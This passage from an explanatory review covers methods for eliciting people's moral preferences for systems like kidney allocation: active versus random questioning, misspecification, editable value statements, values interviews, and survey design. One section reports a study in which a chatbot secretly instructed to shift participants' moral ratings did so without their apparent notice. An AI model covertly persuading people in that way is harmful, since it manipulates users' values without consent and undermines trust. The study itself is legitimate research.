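6. Return to step 2, or stop after the planned number of questions.

The three methods differ only in step 2. The baseline draws a pair at random. The two active methods draw 1,000 candidate pairs, rate each one, and ask about the pair with the best rating. All three fit the same kind of linear model in step 5, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions.

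One active method picks the pair closest to the decision boundary, where the fitted model scores both patients equally. With the weights from the first kidney example, one extra dependent (0.4 points) balances four extra years of waiting (0.1 points each), so a pair with this trade-off would be an ideal question. Patients A and B from that example are 1.2 points apart, so the model already predicts A, and the researcher would learn little from the answer "A".

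The other method keeps many plausible models in play and picks the pair on which they disagree most. It comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), by Houlsby and colleagues. The value of a question is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where a prediction p is the chance that the respondent chooses A, and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

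H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for a 50/50 one. The first term is the researcher's current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew which model was right. The difference is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Both averages give more weight to more plausible models.

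Suppose two models are equally plausible, one in which the respondent cares only about dependents and one in which they care only about waiting time.

| Question | Chance of A, dependents model | Chance of A, waiting model | First term | Second term | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has more dependents, B has waited longer | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but the respondent sometimes slips | 80% | 20% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
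| A and B differ only in working hours | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A has more dependents and has waited longer | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer to the first question shows which model is right. On the third, both models predict a 50% chance of each answer, so the response can't help the researcher choose between them. The average prediction is 50% for both questions, so a researcher who looked only at the average couldn't tell them apart. The boundary method has this weakness because it relies on a single fitted model. This could be a problem with moral questions, where people's answers are least reliable when two patients score closely. The disagreement method avoids questions that are close calls under every plausible model.

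### Simulated people

Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people for each setting, most with a linear utility function whose weights were drawn at random between −1 and 1. They varied the number of features from 3 to 15 and the number of questions from 5 to 50. They then checked how many of 1,000 new comparisons the learned weights predicted correctly. The table compares each active method with randomly chosen questions.

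| Simulated person | Disagreement method | Boundary method |
|---|---|---|
| Stable linear preferences, no noise | Wins | Wins |
| 5 features, keeps only the most important one after 10 questions | Ahead within 10 more questions | Recovers more slowly |
| 10 features, makes the same change after 20 or 30 questions | Ties or loses | Ties or loses |
| Decides by if-then rules on a few features | Ties or loses | Ties or loses |
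| Has a few interactions between features | Wins after 30 questions | Wins after 30 questions |
| Heavy response noise | Wins | Roughly ties |
| Preference noise | Mostly ties | Mostly ties |

Active learning does best in the first row, the case its designers usually assume. It loses most clearly when a person with many features changes their preferences late.

### Why old answers mislead

If a person's preferences change, their earlier answers stay in the data and pull the fitted model toward the old preferences, however the researcher chooses questions. In active learning, those answers also determine what to ask next. The researcher therefore keeps asking about trade-offs that were close under the old weights, which may provide little information about the new ones.

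The active methods did better when simulated people's preferences changed less. When people dropped all but their four most important features, both methods recovered well and beat random questions. When people switched to completely new weights, the disagreement method still overtook random questions within 20 questions if there were five features. With ten features, both methods did about as well as random questions or worse.

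Real changes may be closer to the milder simulated cases. In the 2025 kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the people who simplified how they decided did so gradually over several sessions. A complete change of moral outlook halfway through a survey is probably rare. But the simulated people changed only once, while the least stable participants in the kidney study may have kept changing.

### When no model in the class is right

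In the misspecification tests, the researchers fitted linear models to people whose judgments weren't linear. Some people used shallow decision trees, some had interactions between features, and others relied on features that the survey left out, like the respondent who has to guess a patient's age. The further people's judgments were from linear, the smaller the advantage of active learning. With if-then rules and many features, the disagreement method was only marginally better than random questions after 30 comparisons.

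*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) explains why active learning can even do worse than random questioning when all the candidate models are wrong. Random questions give a representative sample of cases, so with enough answers the researcher finds the candidate that fits best overall. Active learning concentrates its questions on certain cases, and a model that fits those may fit the others badly. If the candidates include the right model, an unrepresentative sample doesn't cause this problem.

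The respondent from the previous section gives 0.8 points to a patient with any dependents, however many. In a simplified case, the respondent reports each patient's points directly, and patients have zero to six dependents. The slope of a straight line is easiest to estimate from its two ends, so active learning selects questions about patients with none and patients with six. The fitted weight is then 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13 points per dependent. It would be 0.09 if patients were drawn evenly from the whole range.

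The respondent sees no difference between a patient with six dependents and one with a single dependent. The model built from random questions wrongly gives a gap of 0.43 points, and the model built from active questions does worse, at 0.67. More questions of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

Sloman and colleagues found that this bias grows as the model class gets further from the truth and shrinks if the researcher assumes noisier answers. They saw the same pattern in a simulated experiment on learning preferences, though not with real respondents.

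### Two kinds of noise

Response noise enters after a person has scored both patients, so it mainly changes choices when the two scores are close. Preference noise changes the weights, as if the person had slightly different values for each question. With response noise, the disagreement method beat random questions even when the noise was heavy. At a noise setting of 2, it was ahead after only 20 questions. At almost every setting of preference noise, neither active method beat random questions.

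These results suggest that the source of the noise matters, but part of the contrast may be because the preference noise was larger. Features in the simulation range from 1 to 10, and a change in a feature's weight is multiplied by the difference between the two patients on that feature. If patients' features are spread evenly over that range, a preference noise setting of 1 disturbs the score gap in a typical random pair about as much as a response noise setting of 4.

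In the kidney data, people switched answers mainly on the hard pairs, which looks more like response noise or mild preference noise than heavy preference noise. That is encouraging for the disagreement method. The researchers also tested noise that fades during the survey, as it might when someone gets used to the task. When the noise faded, active learning improved a lot under response noise, but under preference noise it still did better than the alternative only when the noise was small.

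### Possible repairs

Keswani and colleagues suggest several repairs that they haven't tested:

- Ignore the first few answers, or give older answers less weight, so that recent ones determine the next question.
- Include interactions between features by default, with a penalty that removes the ones a respondent doesn't use.
- Let the disagreement method search a wider class, such as linear models and decision trees together.
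- Adapt existing active learning methods that tolerate noise or shifting data.

They acknowledge that most of these fixes require knowing in advance what kind of problem to expect. The first also wastes a quarter of the person's effort, since it ignores ten answers out of 40. A wider class of models makes it harder to find a good question quickly. Assuming more noise, as the work of Sloman and colleagues suggests, is less demanding, and the researcher doesn't need to know exactly what is wrong with the model.

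Keswani and colleagues also mention a fixed set of questions that revealed a lot about earlier respondents. They propose it as a tougher baseline than random questions, but it might be a good method itself. Everyone would get the same questions, so a person's early answers couldn't bias the choice of later ones.

Another safeguard is to mix in some randomly chosen questions and use them only to test the model. Ten such questions are too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely for one person, since a result of 80% could be off by about 25 percentage points either way. Pooled across a few hundred people, the answers would show whether accuracy drops partway through the survey.

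Letting people report indecision may help as well, since it sped up learning when Flanigan and Si used the disagreement method on simulated respondents.

### What happens with real people

The simulations show how active learning can fail, but not how often it does. Keswani and colleagues point out that they simulated people using only linear or tree-based models and tested one problem at a time. Real people may have several of these problems at once. To find out how active learning performs then, researchers need to compare actively chosen questions with random ones on the same kind of respondents.

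Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, did this with 193 online workers. Participants imagined that they worked in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients got critical care beds. The researchers had generated 25 policies and simulated their results with British data. For each policy, participants saw the life years saved, the overall survival rate, and each of six age groups' chances of surviving and of getting a bed.

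The active method came from *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), by Vayanos and colleagues. It aims to recommend a good policy rather than learn every weight. It keeps all the weights that fit a person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency, and gives each policy the lowest score it would get under any of those weights. It then asks the question that would most raise the highest of these scores, assuming the person gives the least helpful answer.

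Each participant answered ten active questions and ten random ones. Half got the active questions first, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their minds. The researchers then used each set of answers to recommend a policy and asked the participant to choose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 (61%) chose the policy from the active questions and 61 (39%) chose the one from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this gap, which is 21 percentage points before rounding, as a 21% advantage. The other 38 participants were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same.

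This is the best human evidence for active learning on a moral question, and the gap is too large to be chance. But the test was a single choice per person, and people often change their answers when the options are close. Participants took an average of six and a half minutes to complete 21 comparisons and the puzzles, so they spent less than 20 seconds on each comparison, though each policy had 14 figures. The study also didn't test whether the learned weights could predict new answers. This method only had to pick from a list of 25 policies, but a kidney allocation system would need to predict new answers because it has to judge patients nobody has asked about.

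Other researchers have used adaptive questions with people, but without a comparison group that answered random questions. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause used adaptive questions to find which mathematical definition of fairness best matched each participant's judgments. They wanted to keep the survey short because the questions were slow to answer and became repetitive. In the heart transplant survey, a two-phase algorithm chose about 40 questions for each of 26 people. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten random questions. Zilberstein and colleagues compared their algorithm with random questions only in simulation, where random questions did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions.

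A language model can also write the questions itself. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgments on topics including when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The questioning improved GPT-4's predictions on this topic, but the study was too small to show that it worked better than having people describe their views in a paragraph. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's questions with random questions and a standard form of active learning only for recommending articles, because they had no ready-made pool of moral questions.

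No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared actively chosen questions with random ones on people's moral judgments. *From Weights to Words* asked people about moral dilemmas, but it selected pairs for a mix of similar and contrasting options, not based on earlier answers.

### Random questions are hard to beat elsewhere too

Recent results outside ethics are mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on robot control, where a system learns which movements people prefer. Its main experiments used simulated answers, and on most tasks the new active method did at least as well as its competitors. With real people's answers, no active method beat a version of itself that chose questions at random. However, those answers came from many people, and none of the methods predicted them well. An active method that models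 one person at a time might have done better.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of training data for small language models, using AI judges in place of people. Active selection barely improved the results, and each round took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests the improvement was small partly because the models already know so much that almost any data will do. That explanation wouldn't apply to a kidney model that starts with no information about a respondent's weights.

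*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which also used an AI judge, found that the selection method can make a big difference. One method raised a model's average benchmark score by 0.111, but another raised it by 0.036, which was less than the 0.046 gain from random selection.

So we have little reason to think that active learning fails only on moral preferences. It may still fail more often on them, and a fairly cheap experiment could help settle whether it does. Each participant would answer 25 active and 25 random questions about kidney patients, with the order of the two sets randomized as in the COVID-19 study. Ten further random questions would test the model fitted to each set. Repeating the experiment with films would show whether active learning loses more of its advantage when the choices are moral.

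## Asking for reasons and letting people correct the model

Even a well-chosen question yields only a choice, without the reasons for it. Suppose a respondent gives a kidney to the patient who has more dependents, has waited longer and drinks less. Any of these differences could explain the answer, and a single choice doesn't show how much each one mattered. If the respondent adds "her children need her", the researcher knows that the dependents explain most of the choice.

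Asking for reasons can also show why a respondent's answers changed. The respondent whose weight on dependents fell to zero could say whether they had decided that dependents shouldn't count or had just stopped reading that line. If a researcher shows respondents what the model inferred about them, they can also point out its errors.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that collecting more choices can't supply this information, because a ranking of options doesn't record the reasons behind it. Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Researchers also need some idea of what people value before they can choose their questions. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know that a conflict between honesty and kindness would be revealing.

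### Turning weights into sentences

*From Weights to Words* presents a way to tell people what a model infers from their choices and let them correct it. The options in this study were written descriptions, and a language model converted each one into 4,096 numbers. A Bradley–Terry model with a weight for every number would need far more answers than one person can give. The researchers cut the weights down to ten, each with a name, in four steps:

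1. A language model read 100 pairs of options and wrote five reasons for choosing each option.
2. It condensed the reasons into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. The study used ten per subject.
3. It compared options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these comparisons into scores.
4. A regression found the mix of the 4,096 numbers that best predicted the scores on each dimension.

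On the "privacy" dimension, for example, one end is actions that expose someone to public attention, and the other is actions that protect personal boundaries. If a participant picks the more private of two actions, the system can state the inference: "You prioritize privacy."

The researchers ran the same experiment with 450 people on everyday moral dilemmas and with 449 others on films. Everyone made 20 choices. The dilemmas study asked which action was "more ethical or understandable", and the films study asked which film people would rather watch right now. Each study had three groups of about 150:

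- The choices-only group saw no statements.
- The keep-or-remove group saw three statements after each choice and could keep or remove each one.
- The five-level group could change the strength of each statement, from "downplay" to "prioritize" for dilemmas and from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films.

The model then looks for the ten weights, θ, that make this total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

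Here θ̄ stands for the weights that the person's edited statements imply, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares. The λ term discourages large weights, and μ sets how much the statements count relative to the choices. Suppose someone's choices suggest a weight of 1 on privacy, but they remove every statement about privacy. Then θ̄ is zero for privacy, and the fitted weight falls below 1, getting closer to zero as μ increases.

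### What the corrections achieved

To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each of a person's 20 choices from the other 19. They also fitted a comparison model for each person. In the choices-only group, this model used ten random mixes of the 4,096 numbers in place of the named dimensions. In the other groups, it used the named dimensions without the edits. At the end, people in the editing groups said which model's summary described them better, and everyone rated one prediction from each model.

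| Result | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain from named dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Accuracy gain from keeping or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Accuracy gain from choosing among five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Preference for the edited summary, keep or remove | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Preference for the edited summary, five levels | +0.64 | +1.37 |
| Higher rating for the edited prediction, keep or remove | +0.43 | +0.70 |
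| Higher rating for the edited prediction, five levels | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy gains are in percentage points, and the other rows are in points on a rating scale. A gain of 4.5 percentage points means about one more correct prediction in a session of 20 choices.

The top row overstates the advantage of the named dimensions, because random mixes are easy to beat. The researchers also tried principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the ten mixes along which the options vary most. It did about as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Using dimensions that people can read therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but most of the 8.1 points probably didn't come from the names.

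The accuracy gains from editing depend on the settings. The figures in the table use settings that the researchers tuned after the experiment and tested on people not included in the tuning. Participants judged summaries and predictions produced with the settings used during the experiment. With those settings, editing raised accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. For a new topic, the researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people to find good settings.

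It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the corrections. The system derives its statements from the person's choices, so even someone who keeps every statement changes the fitted weights. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the edited model with one that uses the same statements before editing.

Editing helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without edits converged.

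### Do dilemmas behave differently from films?

The two studies compare judgments about what is right with choices for one's own enjoyment, the contrast that Keswani and colleagues base their argument on. The results are mostly alike. The named dimensions helped in both studies, and so did choosing among five levels, by almost the same amount.

The clearest difference between dilemmas and films is that keeping or removing statements improved predictions only for dilemmas. The gap is 5.2 percentage points, more than four times its standard error judging by the reported effect sizes, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the five-level version did not help more on dilemmas than on films, and it should have if moral preferences were simply easier to correct in words.

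People's opinions of the summaries showed the opposite pattern. They favored the edited summary about twice as strongly for films, which the researchers take as a sign that tastes in films are easier to put into words.

The researchers' own simulations suggest that the difference in accuracy may have little to do with morality. They created artificial participants who cared about two or three of the ten dimensions, in the same way for both subjects. With these participants, the two kinds of editing raised accuracy by 3.7 and 5.7 points on dilemmas, but by only 1.2 points each on films. The artificial participants had no moral views, so the gap must come from the options, the dimensions, the settings or chance. (Each figure rests on 50 artificial participants, so it is only approximate.)

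The dimensions for the dilemmas are also a questionable summary of moral thought. They include efficiency, creativity and financial prudence, but none is specifically about harm or fairness. "Moral integrity" covers actions that fit personal ethics and honesty, so it may partly measure the language model's judgment of how ethical an action is. The researchers acknowledge that the dimensions may carry biases from the language model that wrote them, and they didn't check the list against an independent one. Some participants may never have seen a statement that described their actual reasons.

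So the comparison gives little evidence that moral preferences need a different kind of model. It does show that a correction tool that works for one subject may fail for another, which is a reason to test such tools on moral questions before relying on them there.

The films study also found that the keep-or-remove group clearly preferred the edited summaries of themselves, although the edits did not improve predictions of their choices. Moral judgments have no later experience to check them against, so it would be easy to mistake a respondent's approval for proof that the model is right.

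### Inferring values from written explanations

Researchers can ask people to explain their choices in their own words instead of showing them ready-made statements. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, did this with a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 wrote at least one explanation. Annotators marked the values each explanation mentioned, and the study used the five most common.

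The simplest method uses only the points. It links each policy to every value mentioned in at least 20 explanations of that policy, and gives each linked value all of the policy's points. A better method also uses what the person wrote. If someone mentions one value when explaining a policy, any unmentioned value that currently ranks above it loses that policy's points.

A hypothetical participant might give 20 points to having the municipality take the lead, 50 to letting residents do it themselves, 20 to large-scale generation in a few places, and 10 to energy storage. Their only stated reason for the 50 points is self-determination.

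| Value | From the points alone | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 80 | 80 |
| Leadership | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 70 | 70 |

Self-determination moves from third place to first. The rule is crude, though. Leadership and cooperation already ranked below self-determination, so they keep their points from the residents' policy even though the participant didn't mention them.

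Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators to read people's points and explanations and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. The best method combined this rule with two others. Where the evaluators agreed with each other, it matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. A method that used only the explanations did almost as well.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six policies, so the points-only method ranked it first or tied for first for every participant. A better points-only method would have been harder to beat. The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. They had also read the same explanations that the methods that did better relied on. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

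When someone's points and explanations conflict, the system could ask them about the conflict. In a simulation with the survey data, Liscio and colleagues tried starting with the people whose points and explanations conflicted most. This worked no better than picking people at random, partly because it tended to select people who had written very little.

### Interviews about values

An interviewer can follow up on a vague explanation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot and discussed what the chatbot should consider in its reply. One request came from a Christian girl who was thinking about having an abortion.

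To get past a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer could ask what good thing that rule protects, when the person had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values card", which lists what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. For example, honesty might mean noticing how others could misread their words for one person, and noticing where their evidence runs out for another. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

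To rank the values, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value captures what was important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

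The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the judgment that B is wiser than A also raises C's score. This can bring out expertise that a simple vote would miss. Among 60 people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a direct vote count.

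About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. But as the films study showed, approval doesn't establish accuracy, and Klingefjord and colleagues didn't test whether the cards predict what people would choose.

The stories are a bigger concern. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move sound like a gain in wisdom, so a vote might partly reflect the quality of the storytelling. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using real accounts of people changing their values. They could also write an equally good story in which someone moves in the opposite direction, away from the supposedly wiser value. If participants approved of both stories, the arrow would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

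A moral graph also doesn't determine which of two patients should get a kidney. A chatbot could use the graph to work out what to consider in a conversation, but an allocation system would still need a way to turn the values into scores. The *Full-Stack Alignment* paper, which all three of the moral graph's creators co-wrote, proposes "thick models of value" that represent reasons and shared norms as well as rankings. Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

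### Reasons that people make up afterwards

All these methods assume that the reasons people give are related to their judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments mostly come from intuition rather than reasoning. Moral dumbfounding, where someone insists that an act is wrong even after giving up each reason as an interviewer rebuts it, supports this view. If people often make up the reasons they give, a model that learns from those reasons will describe them rather than what led to the judgments.

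Liscio and colleagues respond that they aren't trying to model how individuals reach moral decisions. They study valuing as a deliberate process because they want to make public participation more legitimate. That is a reasonable aim for a policy survey, but it avoids the objection.

A better reply is to test whether the reasons predict anything. On dilemmas, removing statements about privacy or tradition apparently helped a model predict people's other choices, which it shouldn't have done if their reasons had nothing to do with their choices. But the participants were reacting to reasons that the system suggested, which may be easier than coming up with their own. They may also keep a reason because it flatters them, since few people will want to remove "You prioritize moral integrity". Reasons in people's own words did less well in the heart transplant survey, where Zilberstein and colleagues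 found that language models given those reasons did no better than the plain linear model.

A reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. Suppose someone keeps picking the younger patient but says, after thinking about it, that age shouldn't count. Their statement doesn't predict their next choice well, but it may reflect what they want a hospital to do better than their choices do. The researcher should then keep two models, one of the choices and one of the stated view, and ask the respondent which one the system should follow.

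### Conversations that change the answer

Asking for reasons can also change what people think. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, people said GPT-4's questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. Participants in the moral graph study said they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them. These changes may reflect the kind of reflection a designer hopes for, but they could also be due to the chatbot's influence.

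Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested how much a chatbot can change people's moral judgments when instructed to. In Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to shift their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

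| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were about half a point toward leniency and one and a quarter points toward strictness, and they were still there after two weeks. The later ratings didn't differ significantly from those right after the conversation, though Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing. The chatbot had less influence on how much punishment people thought the act deserved, with a small overall shift that had disappeared by the follow-up.

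Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, although these ratings measure that only indirectly.

Some of the lasting change toward leniency might have happened without any persuasion. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and their own ratings determined the direction, which was random only when the rating was exactly 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway. In the neutral condition, ratings above 5 held steady right after the chat but had dropped by the follow-up.

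Five minutes of thinking about an act could also make people see both sides and moderate their view, whatever the chatbot says. The neutral chats can't rule this out because they weren't about the acts. The study had no condition in which a chatbot asked about the act without trying to persuade anyone, which is the most important condition for preference elicitation.

An interviewer that only asks questions should influence people less than one told to persuade them, but it may still have some influence. It chooses what to ask about, and it may suggest the words people use to describe their values. Even the five-level statements come with an answer already selected. A researcher could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to a neutral interview or a plain survey about the same kidney patients, then giving everyone the same new pairs of patients that day and again two weeks later.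 If the groups chose differently, the researcher could show the interviewed people the exchange that came just before they changed their minds and ask whether they still think it was a good reason to change.

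## Deciding which features, people and answers count

Before anyone answers a question about which patient should get a kidney, a designer decides which facts to show, how to word them and whom to ask. Afterwards, the designer decides which answers to trust and how to combine them. Each of these decisions can change who gets the kidney, and respondents usually have little say in them.

### Which features to list

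*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Borg and colleagues, 2020) began with a survey of which patient attributes people thought should matter. More of them named health-related behavior than general health. The researchers then built eight patient profiles from three features: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission).

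When people compared these profiles, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of the time, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6.4%. Drinking seemed to matter more than cancer. Among the 70-year-olds, the light drinker with cancer won 36.3% of comparisons, while the heavy drinker without cancer won 23.6%.

With so few features, it is hard to tell why drinking mattered. Respondents may have blamed heavy drinkers for their illness, or expected a new kidney to do them less good. Keswani and colleagues' 2025 kidney study separates these reasons better because it tells respondents how many years of life a patient would gain and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Respondents have less need to guess either from the patient's drinking, so the weight they give drinking is closer to a judgment about past behavior.

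Guesses about missing features can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a respondent cares only about years of life gained, at 0.05 points per year, but the survey shows only age. The respondent assumes that a 30-year-old would gain 25 years and a 70-year-old five, which puts the younger patient one point ahead. The model attributes that point to age. If the hospital later must choose between a 30-year-old who would gain four years and a 70-year-old who would gain eight, the model still scores the younger patient one point higher, although the respondent would favor the older patient by 0.2 points.

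A longer list also has drawbacks, because fitting the model takes more answers and people may assume that a feature is relevant because the researcher included it. In their interviews, Keswani and colleagues found that people disagreed about which features should count. People can ignore a feature they object to, but it will still affect the combined model if others use it. They also have no way to add a feature they care about that isn't on the list.

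A designer could include a contested feature such as age in the survey but keep it out of the final system. The safest way is to fit the model with age included and then set its weight to zero. If the designer instead refits the model without age, correlated features like life expectancy will absorb part of that weight.

### How to describe the patients and the decision-maker

The 2025 kidney study defined "past violent crimes" for participants as convictions for serious violence, such as murder, robbery or sexual assault. If a survey used only the term "criminal record", some people would picture shoplifting and probably impose a smaller penalty. A hospital that applied the penalty for violence to a database of all convictions would treat a shoplifter like a robber, even though respondents had chosen that penalty only for serious violence.

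The instructions also said that patients live about five years on average without a transplant. This figure helps people who know little about kidney disease, but it gives them a benchmark too. A researcher could measure how much the benchmark affects their answers by leaving it out for a random half of participants.

People's answers may also depend on who makes the decision. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, discuss evidence that people don't always judge humans and AI systems by the same standards, and also consider how people judge the systems' designers. Asking which patient a doctor should choose could therefore produce different weights from asking which patient a program should choose, so a survey meant for an allocation system should name the system as the decision-maker.

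### Whom to ask

For their study of two-option and four-option dilemmas, Choi and colleagues recruited 24 women and seven men. They provisionally labeled the most popular option in each dilemma the "human preference". With five judges and four options, two votes can be enough for an option to get that label. Preferences identified this way would be a poor basis for deciding what a public system should do, but that doesn't undermine the finding that people often want an option nobody offered.

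A huge sample can be unrepresentative as well. The Moral Machine collected tens of millions of decisions from people who chose to visit a website. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) cites a study that asked people in Switzerland the same questions and found that their preferences differed from those of people in other countries. A manufacturer cannot determine by collecting more data whether a car sold in Switzerland should follow Swiss views or the world's.

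The mix of people can even reverse a result that everyone agrees on. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that many ways of combining moral evaluations violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The paper treats this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. In the following invented example, staff and patients give two allocation rules scores out of ten.

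| Group | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people, average 9 | 80 people, average 8 |
| Patients | 80 people, average 4 | 20 people, average 3 |
| Everyone | Average 5 | Average 7 |

Both groups rate rule X one point higher than rule Y, yet the pooled ratings put rule Y ahead by two points. This happens because staff give higher ratings in general, and most of the people who rated rule Y were staff. The researcher can avoid this reversal by having everyone rate both rules, or by comparing the rules within each group before combining the groups.

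### What people think and what is right

Even a perfect survey of a perfect sample shows only what people think. If 80% of the public would put former prisoners at the back of the line for a kidney, that wouldn't make it right to do so. Noothigattu and colleagues turned to public opinion because ethicists haven't agreed on principles to program in. That is a reason to consult people, but their answers could still reflect a widely shared prejudice.

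The Moral Machine's results conflict with the German commission's rejection of any distinction by age, and the data can do little to settle what should follow from that. Johnston and colleagues consider the conflict a strong reason to ask the public about policy, but someone who agrees with the commission could just as easily see it as a reason to keep public preferences out of the car's programming.

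Which answers should count depends partly on why the designer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate chatbot responses. They may be extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence about some fact (possibly a moral one), or exercising authority on behalf of the public. In a kidney survey, these roles call for different respondents and different treatment of answers that look wrong.

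| Role of the answers | Whom to ask | What to do with an answer that looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who understand the designers' standards | Replace it with what the designers would say |
| Evidence about what is right | People likely to judge well | Give it less weight, or try to correct the error |
| Authority to decide | A representative sample of those with a right to a say | Let it stand, unless it breaks a limit set in advance |

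Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) proposes correcting people's moral judgments so that an AI system follows something closer to what they would say if they knew the facts, understood the question and judged impartially. Its test case is kidney allocation. Such corrections are easier to defend if people's answers are treated as evidence than if they carry authority, as votes do, since people don't lose their vote for being badly informed.

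Past crimes are a good test of the proposal, because people can give the same answers for very different reasons.

| Why a respondent penalizes past crimes | Type of problem | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| They overestimate how many former offenders commit another crime | Ignorance | Give the figures and ask again |
| They thought the number included minor offenses | Confusion | Explain the feature and ask again |
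| They associate offenders with a group they dislike | Bias | Hide the feature or set its weight to zero |
| They believe that serious violence weakens a person's claim to scarce help | Perhaps none | No correction, though others may argue against it |

Suppose patient A from the first kidney example, who scored 3.15 points to B's 1.95 and had a 0.77 chance of being chosen, has two convictions. A penalty of 0.8 points per conviction lowers A's chance to 0.40. If the respondent learns that few former offenders commit another crime and halves the penalty, A's chance rises to 0.60. If a designer considers the penalty a bias and removes it, A's chance returns to 0.77. Either correction can therefore reverse the decision, and the respondent's choices alone don't show which correction is justified.

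The case for correction is strongest when the respondent would accept it. For example, few people would want a patient to be denied a kidney because they themselves had misread a survey. The hardest case is the respondent in the last row. Someone who thinks that nobody can forfeit a claim to medical care may call this respondent's view a bias, but the respondent may have held it for years and be able to defend it. A designer who sets the weight to zero is then overruling the respondent, even if the software labels the result an idealized preference.

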